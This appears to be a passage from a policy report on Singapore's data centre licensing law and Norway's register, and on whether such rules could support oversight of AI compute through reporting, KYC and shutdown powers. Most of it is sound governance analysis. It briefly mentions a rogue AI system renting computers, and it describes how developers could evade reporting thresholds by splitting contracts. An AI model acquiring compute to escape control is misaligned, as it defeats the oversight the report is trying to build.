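Singapore will soon require a government licence to run a data centre above a modest size, and Norway already requires operators to register. Both countries use a facility's electrical power as the starting test for whether the rules apply, so an AI cluster can be covered even if no hospital, bank or ministry depends on it. Singapore is a security partner of the United States and lets US ships and aircraft use its bases, but the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. Norway is a founding member of NATO.

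Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs, Lee reports. The law will take effect on a date the minister announces in the official gazette, and the minister appears not to have set one by early December. Singapore Law Watch reported before the vote that companies would need their licences by mid-2027. Existing operators will have six months from the start date to apply, so a start around the new year would be consistent with that timing.

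### A licence from 3 MW and another from 10 MW

Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) creates two licences, both issued by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the communications regulator. The first, the data centre licence, mainly concerns energy and water. Anyone who operates a data centre with a "critical IT load" of 3 MW or more needs one, including a company that runs the site only for its own use.

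The Bill defines critical IT load as the maximum power that a site is designed to supply to computing and network equipment, so a half-empty hall counts at its full capacity. The drafters adapted this definition from West Virginia's state code, and it is close to the UK's rated IT load. AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) instead describes critical IT load as the power the equipment uses in operation. The 3 MW threshold is higher than the 1 MW at which most UK data centres would be regulated, and a tenth of the 30 MW proposed in Australia. A 3 MW site could hold roughly 700 to 1,200 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips.

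The second licence is for "major foundational digital infrastructure" and covers security and resilience. Data centres of 10 MW or more need this licence if they serve outside customers. So do cloud providers that have averaged at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore over the previous three years. Only revenue from renting out raw computing power or platforms on which customers run their own software counts towards that threshold, not sales of finished applications.

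| Site or company | Data centre licence | Infrastructure licence |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation site of 3 MW to just under 10 MW | Yes | No |
| Colocation site of 10 MW or more | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company's own site of 10 MW or more | Yes | Yes |
| AI developer's private training cluster of 3 MW or more | Yes | No |
| Cloud provider above S$100 million that rents all its space | No | Yes |
| University's research cluster | No | No |

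Lee says about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres cross the thresholds for the infrastructure licence, which would be around 47 sites. The government has not named them. More sites should need the 3 MW licence, but there is no published count.

### The private cluster gets the lighter rules

An AI developer that built a 200 MW cluster in Singapore and used it only to train its own models would need the data centre licence but not the infrastructure licence. The regulator would check how efficiently the building used electricity, but Singapore's Bill would not require the developer to protect its models from theft or report a break-in. The UK Bill would impose security duties on a developer running the same cluster in the UK. Singapore's choice makes sense if the aim is to prevent outages that spread to many businesses, because nobody else's service would stop if the cluster failed.

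The position could change once the developer sold access to its models. A data centre of 10 MW or more needs the infrastructure licence if its operator uses it to provide a cloud computing service to others, and this part of the Bill does not exclude finished applications. A site that only served a chatbot to paying customers might therefore need the licence. A site that alternated between training models and serving customers is harder to classify.

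The revenue test counts payments from any "user in Singapore", which includes any business registered there, even if the provider's machines are abroad. If the Singapore subsidiary of a foreign AI company rented chips in a Malaysian data centre, its payments would count towards the provider's S$100 million. A provider with a large cluster in Singapore would have no revenue that counted if it rented the cluster only to individuals and companies based elsewhere. It would still need the infrastructure licence if it ran a building of 10 MW or more, but not if it rented space in someone else's.

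Some sites are exempt from the data centre licence at any size, including data centres that the government and public authorities operate in their own buildings and those that universities and polytechnics dedicate to research. CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) reports that Tan, an MP, questioned the exemptions for government agencies and public authorities. The research exemption is more relevant to oversight of AI compute, because a university could run thousands of AI chips without appearing in IMDA's licensing records.

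### Duties and penalties

Holders of the infrastructure licence must protect their service against physical and cyber threats, reduce the chance of interruptions, plan for recovery and report incidents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) justified these duties by citing past failures. In October 2023 a cooling system broke down at one data centre, and for more than 12 hours customers of major banks had trouble paying or withdrawing money. About 2.5 million transactions failed, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). A fire at another site in 2024 disrupted cloud services used by online shops.

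These duties cover only what the operator controls. In its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), the ministry (MDDI) told companies that customers' own equipment in a colocation data centre would not be covered. As under the UK Bill, a tenant could therefore protect its servers badly without putting the operator in breach.

Holders of the data centre licence must meet a standard for power usage effectiveness (PUE) and report on their compliance, normally once a year. PUE is the site's total power consumption divided by that of its computing equipment, so a perfect score is 1.

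Singapore can fine a company that breaches its duties under either licence up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in the country, whichever is higher. For a big cloud provider with many local customers, 10% is a serious penalty. A foreign AI developer that trains models in Singapore but sells them elsewhere may have hardly any local turnover, so its maximum fine would be S$1 million, which is small next to the cost of a large cluster.

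The penalty for having no licence is lower still: a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. This seems the wrong way round for oversight, because a hidden cluster is more worrying than a licensed one that misses an efficiency target. However, directors can be personally liable if they knew of the offence and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it, and a site that uses many megawatts is hard to hide in Singapore, which rations power for data centres.

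### What companies and MPs objected to

IMDA has yet to set most of the details, including the PUE limits, the security measures, the kinds of incident that companies must report and the deadlines for reporting them. It also has to explain how to calculate cloud revenue and critical IT load. It plans separate codes of practice for colocation and cloud data centres.

Nineteen MPs debated the bill for five hours over two days. Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether its requirements would make Singapore less competitive and send investment to neighbouring countries. Neo Kok Beng and Shawn Loh asked whether the government would help to upgrade older data centres, which may need expensive new cooling to meet an efficiency standard. Henry Kwek argued that enough capacity for AI would create jobs and keep Singapore relevant to the world (CNA, *Henry Kwek on Digital Infrastructure Bill*,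 2026).

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who took the Bill through Parliament, replied that clear rules give investors certainty and that the law leaves the government free to adjust the detailed requirements as circumstances change. That freedom reduces the certainty, because a company deciding today whether to build in Singapore knows that it will need a licence, but not how efficient its site must be or what compliance will cost.

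His comparison with other countries is more persuasive. Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026, and Spain and Australia are preparing laws, so an investor might not escape regulation by going elsewhere. Singapore is also short of land, power and water, and would have to limit its data centres even without the Bill.

The 25 organisations that answered the consultation in July broadly supported the Bill but worried about time and paperwork. MDDI promised a smooth transition and said it would recognise existing certificates where it can and might offer a single application form for both licences. Companies that would otherwise have to report a cyber incident twice will report it only to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency.

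### AI was a reason for the law, but chip smuggling was not

The government has openly linked the law to AI. It announced its plans at the launch of an AI test facility run by the telecoms company Singtel and NVIDIA, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Spore announces plans to tighten data centre rules*. In September MDDI wrote that AI was driving a rapid rise in demand for computing power, and that Singapore had to grow its capacity in a disciplined way. When the MP Poh Li San asked whether the push for AI would require more than the planned 300 MW of extra capacity, MDDI cited the Bill in its answer.

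AI appears throughout as a heavy user of scarce electricity. None of the reasons MDDI gave in its September release or its reply to the consultation was about dangerous models or the people who train them.

MDDI's two documents do not mention the diversion of export-controlled chips either, although in February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The case drew attention because the servers may have contained NVIDIA chips. The licences would do little against that kind of fraud, because servers that pass through a warehouse on their way to another country never enter a licensed data centre, and operators do not have to report chips arriving or leaving.

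### Owners, customers and chips

The data centre licence gives IMDA fairly good information about owners. An operator must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5% or more of its shares or votes, or has dropped below that level. The stakes of relatives, business partners and related companies count together. The operator must also report anyone who controls its policy from behind the scenes, even if that person owns no shares. Companies objected that a 5% holder often has no real influence, especially if it is a passive investment fund. MDDI replied that it needed to see who owned data centres, and that Singapore uses the same threshold for banks, telecoms, electricity and gas.

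This is a duty to report, so IMDA does not approve share purchases as UK ministers do under investment screening. Any transfer of the licence itself does require IMDA's approval, and IMDA can refuse to grant or renew a licence on national security grounds.

The Bill does not require licensees to disclose their customers, their chips or what the chips are used for. IMDA could still obtain some of this information. It decides what a company must supply with its application, and it can attach any conditions to a licence, though presumably they would have to relate to the purposes of the law. Its officers can also demand whatever they reasonably need to check compliance, and a licensee cannot use a promise of confidentiality to a tenant as grounds to refuse. This is useful because many AI developers will have confidentiality clauses in their leases.

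Energy efficiency standards offer the best route to a list of chips. The Bill allows IMDA to set them for the computing equipment in a data centre, including customers' equipment. To enforce a standard, IMDA would need to know what equipment was there, and an inspector could check it with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. Operators objected that they have limited knowledge of their customers' servers, and MDDI agreed not to impose a standard at first. It has asked operators to talk to customers about how efficient their equipment is and when they plan to replace it. Those conversations could produce a rough inventory, but the operators would hold it.

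Singapore can also get information from operators because its power is scarce. The government awards new capacity through competitions, and in August four operators won a combined 200 MW. A company that wants 50 MW will answer detailed questions to get it, much as Japanese cloud companies did for subsidies. The Bill lets IMDA turn applicants' promises about clean energy or economic value into licence conditions, but existing sites generally made no such promises.

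Officials must keep what they learn secret, and the Bill does not create a public register. But it allows IMDA to share information with a foreign government under an agreement between the two countries, as long as disclosure is unlikely to harm the public interest. Australia's law does not list foreign governments among those that can receive its register entries, so Singapore has a clearer legal route for comparing records of large clusters with a partner.

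### Closing a data centre in the public interest

IMDA can suspend a data centre licence for up to a year, or revoke it, if it is "undesirable in the public interest" for the operator to continue. The Bill does not define the public interest. Unlike the UK's national security directions, this power does not require a compromised computer system or the threat of one, so in principle IMDA could use it against a developer training a dangerous model on secure systems.

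The power has several weaknesses. IMDA must first hear the operator, and a suspension or revocation takes effect at least 14 days after IMDA serves the order, by which time a training run might be finished. Closing a colocation site would also cut off every other tenant. Since this part of the Bill is about energy and water, an operator could argue that Parliament never meant it for AI safety. An appeal would go to the minister, whose decision is final, and the order would normally stay in force during the appeal.

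For less serious cases IMDA can instead lower the critical IT load at which a site may run, which is an unusual power. The 14-day delay does not apply to such an order. A private cluster cut from 100 MW to 20 MW would train its models much more slowly. At a colocation site the operator would choose which customers' machines to switch off, and might leave running the ones that worried the government. An operator that ignored a revocation would face only the modest fines for running without a licence, and the Bill does not let IMDA itself disconnect the site.

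The minister also has a separate emergency power to direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to national security, public safety or the economy. Those measures can include handing over real-time data from computers, and refusing is punishable by up to 10 years in prison. But the threat must arise from a danger to the continuous provision of a major data centre or cloud service. The minister could therefore use the power if an AI agent were attacking a large cloud provider, but not if a developer were training a model in its own building, because that would not endanger such a service.

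### Norway's register

Norway brought data centres into its telecoms law with a new Electronic Communications Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Operators must register with the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) and keep their services adequately secure. The duty appears to start at 0.5 MW of subscribed power, the capacity an operator has reserved on the grid. Because that figure includes cooling, a site at the threshold could run little more than one current AI rack. If the threshold is 0.5 MW, the register covers smaller sites than the UK Bill or Singapore's licences would.

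Norwegian ministers wanted to know what was using the country's cheap hydropower. In April 2024 Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, told the newspaper VG that the government wanted to be able to shut out unwanted projects, and ministers gave cryptocurrency mining as an example. They described a register that would show who owned a data centre, who ran it and what kind of digital services it offered. In June 2025 the government said it would prepare a temporary ban on new data centres for the most power-intensive kinds of cryptocurrency mining.

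Norway therefore wants to know what data centres are used for, which Singapore's law does not address. Crypto miners and AI developers both run large numbers of specialised processors around the clock, so a government that wants to ban mining and welcome AI needs a way to tell them apart. A description of services would identify a company that mines cryptocurrency or trains AI in its own building. It would reveal much less about a colocation site, whose operator could truthfully answer that it rents out space and power.

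Nkom should be able to see from the register which sites exist and who is behind them, including small sites that Singapore would miss. But the register's general description of services does not include a chip count or a list of tenants. Because Norway registers operators without licensing them, it needs a separate rule to stop an activity. This is why its ministers had to propose a ban on cryptocurrency mining after setting up the register.

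## Could these rules support oversight of AI compute?

Researchers who propose compute oversight want to know who is using AI chips and for what, which is what Norway's ministers wanted to know about hydropower. They would mainly question companies that rent out computing power, but the data centre laws in the UK, Singapore and Norway apply mostly to companies that run the buildings.

### What the proposals ask for

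*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes how governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer chips towards beneficial uses, and enforce rules. To see more, they could make cloud providers and developers report the computing power they use for training, keep an international registry of AI chips, or monitor workloads in ways that protect customers' privacy. One enforcement idea is to block risky training runs unless several parties agree to them. The 19 authors offer these as options and disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

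Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out one proposal in detail. They borrowed the KYC rule from banking, where it helps to catch money launderers. A cloud provider would have to identify any customer whose total use passed a threshold, which the authors suggested setting at the computing power that had trained the leading models of the time. The provider would collect:

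- the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and board members
- the identity and nationality of its key staff and of its ultimate owners
- a short statement of what the computing power is for
- details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it

The provider would then watch for changes in use and report "high-risk" customers to the government. These might include a company on a sanctions list, or one asking for far more computing power than a leading model needs. The provider would not have to read customers' code or data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim also note that checking that each account belongs to a real legal entity could stop a rogue AI system from renting computers.

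*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers, who would secure the machines, keep records of use, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. According to the paper, providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the work has taken. They cannot currently check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

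The US tried part of this with an executive order in October 2023, which introduced reporting requirements for large training runs and very large clusters. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed such reporting to be workable, but accepts that nobody tested it against a company determined to evade it.

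Later proposals are more specific. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make KYC compulsory for large providers as part of a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, with inspectors checking the providers' logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total twice a year to the US agency that enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors. They would multiply four numbers:

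computing used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A 100 MW hall could hold about 80,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, each with a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they averaged 40% of that speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This hall would exceed that threshold in under four days.

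Oversight through providers has limits even if every provider cooperates. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that such oversight is necessary but insufficient. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, can run on machines outside the big clouds. Monitoring how people use a finished model also intrudes on their privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. The case for using data centre law is therefore stronger for overseeing training than for overseeing use.

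Most of this work addresses the US government or an international body that does not yet exist. Ansari notes that the UK relies on developers agreeing to let its AI Security Institute test their models. The clearest attempt to add AI powers to British infrastructure law was Alex Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns. ControlAI, a campaign group, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it helped develop the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

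### One 100 MW hall in five countries

Suppose a foreign AI developer rents a new 100 MW hall from a local operator, installs about 30,000 of its own chips and trains a model to sell abroad. The operator paid for the building and supplies power, cooling and security. No hospital, bank or government agency uses the hall, and neither company receives a subsidy. The table assumes that the UK Bill and Singapore's new law are in force, and that Australia passes its AI standards roughly as ministers have described them.

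| Regime | Who reports | What they report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bill: registration | Operator | Company name, office address, contact details, directors | Ofcom | Within three months |
| UK Bill: incidents | Operator | Significant incidents and near misses | Ofcom and the national incident response team | Outline in 24 hours, full notification in 72 |
| UK investment screening | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
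| Australia: SOCI Act | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
| Australia: proposed data centre standards | Operator | Probably location, capacity and energy use | Not decided | Not decided |
| Australia: proposed duties on frontier developers | Developer | Safety framework and incidents | New AI regulator | Not decided |
| Japan: infrastructure review and subsidies | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
| Japan: investment screening | Developer, if it sets up a Japanese company in a sensitive sector | Details of the investment | National government | Usually before investing |
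| Singapore: licences | Operator | Licence application, energy efficiency, incidents, changes in 5% shareholdings | IMDA | Before opening, then usually yearly for efficiency and within seven days for shareholdings |
| Norway: register | Operator | Owner, operator and type of service | Nkom | On registering |

Japan's government could hear nothing at all if the developer signed the lease through its foreign parent company. Australia would learn the most about the developer, but only if it counted as a frontier AI company. Even then, nothing ministers have announced would make it say which hall it was using. (Foreign investment review could still apply in Australia for unrelated reasons, such as a foreign government owning the developer.)

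In none of the five countries would anyone routinely have to report:

- that this developer is the hall's tenant
- how many chips the hall holds, and which models
- how much computing the developer uses there
- when a training run starts or ends

The tenant's name would be the easiest of these to get, since the operator has it in the lease. The operator may also know roughly how many chips there are, because it had to design the cooling for them, but only the developer knows the exact number and the other two facts.

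The American proposals fit this example awkwardly. Egan and Heim's KYC rule relies on a provider that owns the chips and bills by the chip-hour, but the operator here bills for space and electricity. Under the rule, the operator could check who its tenant was but could not calculate how many operations the tenant had used. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might extend to companies that use their own hardware, and Heim and colleagues say that an AI company should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal. To cover this hall, a law would need to put some duties on whoever controls the chips.

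### The case for building on existing law

Heim and colleagues point out that governments already use private companies to help enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and some countries make telecoms companies keep records of customers' activity. Cloud companies already have legal duties over child abuse images and personal data. Heim and colleagues want to add to existing AI regulation rather than replace it.

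Sobel's amendment went further and worked through infrastructure law, using the UK Bill's definition of a data centre. According to UK Parliament, it would also have required planning and licensing authorities to consider official guidance on using their existing powers to help operators comply.

There is a good practical case for this approach. Ofcom and IMDA will have legal powers to demand information, rules on keeping it confidential, and staff who know the operators. A new AI agency would have to build all of that while arguing with the industry about what counts as a data centre. The UK has spent more than four years on its data centre rules, and adding a few questions to a form that companies already have to fill in should be much faster.

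Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where cloud companies keep their AI chips, explain that under compute governance a state with chips on its territory is probably better placed to impose rules on AI than one without. In the 100 MW example, the developer's staff, bank accounts and customers may all be abroad, but the hall and its chips are within the host government's jurisdiction.

The link between these laws and AI oversight is nonetheless mostly an analyst's inference. The UK's rationale for regulating data centres, in a passage quoted in BCLP's *If you build it, will they come*, says they support services "from patient records and online payments to email services and AI development", but it treats AI development as something to protect from disruption. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the Bill uses a site's capacity as a proxy for how essential it is (Parallel Parliament,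 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). He did not present capacity as a measure of how powerful a model the site could train.

Two governments have stated aims that come closer to overseeing AI compute. The UK's October amendment is meant to help officials understand AI cyber incidents, and Australia has said it wants safety duties for frontier developers. Neither government has said it wants a list of data centres in order to monitor AI training. The suggestion that Ofcom's list, Singapore's licences or Norway's register could serve that purpose is an inference from what the laws allow.

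### Five objections and the replies

**Resilience rules are meant to keep data centres running, but AI oversight may require shutting machines down.** A regulator whose job is to prevent outages may be reluctant to cause one, and an operator that cut off a tenant at an official's request could be sued for breach of contract. However, some infrastructure laws already let officials halt or reduce operations, for example through the UK's national security directions and Singapore's power to reduce a site's load.

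A better reply is to have the infrastructure regulator collect the facts and someone else decide what to do about them. An amendment that MPs debated in June 2026 would have done this for incidents involving AI, by giving the national incident response team 72 hours to pass technical information about them to the AI Security Institute, according to UK Parliament. This division works well for information but helps less with shutdowns, because an operator whose main duty is to keep the power on would still have to carry them out.

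**Megawatts do not measure AI use.** Ansari agrees that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and notes that no published study shows how often a test based on it would mistake other work for AI training. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Colocation operators also would not normally have the chip activity data.

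Megawatts are still a good enough measure for deciding whom to ask, and they help the regulator check the answers. Suppose the developer declared only 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Their racks would draw about 32 MW at full power, or perhaps 43 MW with networking and storage. If the hall's meter showed 90 MW, the regulator would know that the declaration was incomplete.

**Customers can move abroad.** This is a serious problem for any strict regime, and Heim and colleagues say their own scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Even among close partners, a developer that disliked Singapore's licences could build in Japan and might report nothing.

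But a short reporting duty is unlikely to make anyone move. The developer in the example needs 100 MW of power, which is scarce, and would probably not give up a finished hall to avoid filling in a form. Partner governments could also agree to ask the same questions. Banking offers a precedent. Countries follow common know-your-customer (KYC) standards, and Egan and Heim count 166 national financial intelligence units in an information-sharing network. The objection is much stronger against a power to halt training, because a developer could lose months of work.

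**Secrecy prevents public scrutiny.** Australia's register is confidential, Japan does not publish how many reviews lead to orders, and a UK minister can forbid a company to reveal that it has received a direction. If AI oversight relied on these rules, the public might never learn whether officials were watching the right sites or treating developers fairly.

Some secrecy is justified. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of compute governance, and a list of the country's largest stores of AI chips would interest thieves and foreign spies. But a regulator could publish totals, such as the number of large sites, their combined capacity and the number of orders issued, without identifying anyone. Sobel's amendment also shows that a strong power can be fairly open. According to UK Parliament's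 text, a minister who ordered a shutdown would have had to give Parliament the reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

**Governments may use the information for other purposes.** Officials who collect customers' names to assess AI risks may later want them for tax, policing or immigration. In the June debate on the UK Bill, the Conservative MP Iain Duncan Smith raised a similar worry, arguing that foreign governments could use information shared under the Bill to identify and harass dissidents living in Britain. The government's plan to limit sharing to certain European countries and the Five Eyes would remove much of that danger, but it came only after Parliament noticed the problem.

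The usual reply is to write limits into the law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, imposing controls in advance only where the risks justify them, and reviewing the rules regularly. A duty that covered only customers with contracts for 10 MW or more would affect almost no one except companies renting space for about 3,000 or more current chips. These limits help, but a later government can repeal them, which is a reason to collect no more information than the task requires.

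### The smallest changes that would close the gaps

A government could learn most of what is missing in the 100 MW example from three additions to a return that operators already file, or soon will:

1. the address and capacity of each site
2. the name and home country of every customer with a contract for 10 MW or more
3. the number and model of AI chips that each of those customers has installed

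The operator can answer the first two from its own records. The customer should answer the third, and it could send the figures straight to the regulator, as some suppliers do in Japan's infrastructure review. To enforce this, the law could forbid operators from supplying 10 MW or more to any customer that had not filed. That duty would fall on the operator, which the regulator already knows and which has premises in the country.

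| Country | Smallest useful change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Add the three items to Ofcom's registration details | Ministers, by regulations with Parliament's approval, once the Bill is law |
| Australia | Include them in the planned AI standards for large data centres | Parliament, in legislation expected in 2027 |
| Japan | Ask every large data centre for its location, and use METI's subsidy form for the chips | METI, by surveying cloud companies. Compulsory returns from all operators would probably need a new law |
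| Singapore | Ask for the items in licence applications and yearly reports | IMDA, if it can connect them to energy or security |
| Norway | Add large customers and their chips to the register | The government or parliament |

In the UK, ministers could probably justify the chip count as a security measure, but the rule against supplying a customer that had not filed might need a separate Act.

The paperwork would take little staff time. If each of the UK's roughly 170 colocation operators spent a full week a year on the extra questions, the total would equal the work of about four full-time staff, and most operators would have no customer large enough to report. Regulators would need a secure database and a few engineers who could recognise an implausible answer. For developers, the main drawback would be the risk that a leak revealed their plans to competitors.

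Full KYC would cost more. Banks and other financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the US in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for computing, because the rule would apply to a handful of very large customers instead of millions of bank accounts. A reporting rule also needs enforcement. American banks largely ignored theirs until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers then split their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

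An AI developer could do the same by renting 9 MW from each of several operators. Training one model across separate sites is harder than dividing up cash, but the threshold should still apply to the total capacity a customer rents in the country. Each operator would then have to report smaller contracts too, perhaps from 1 MW, so that the regulator could add them up.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a twice-yearly report of computing used, which would be a sensible next step for cloud providers. They already have the billing records, and Ansari rates monitoring based on such records as possible now. Where a developer rents a data-centre hall, it would have to report on itself, and the regulator could check its reports only against the electricity meter. Chips that securely count their own operations could eventually solve this, but according to the estimates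 Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take about four more years before enough of them were in use.

A government would need a new power to stop the training run. None of these changes would provide one, and existing emergency powers mostly depend on a cyberattack or a threat to an essential service. Sobel's clause would be a reasonable starting point if Parliament extended it to models still in training. It offered some remedy for mistakes, since the High Court could have cancelled the requirements or ordered compensation. But the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting, so even a shutdown intended to be brief could have kept the hall closed for some time. Operators would also have had to pay for equipment and regular drills. A power that imposes these burdens should have its own legislation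 and debate, but ministers could add the reporting questions much sooner.
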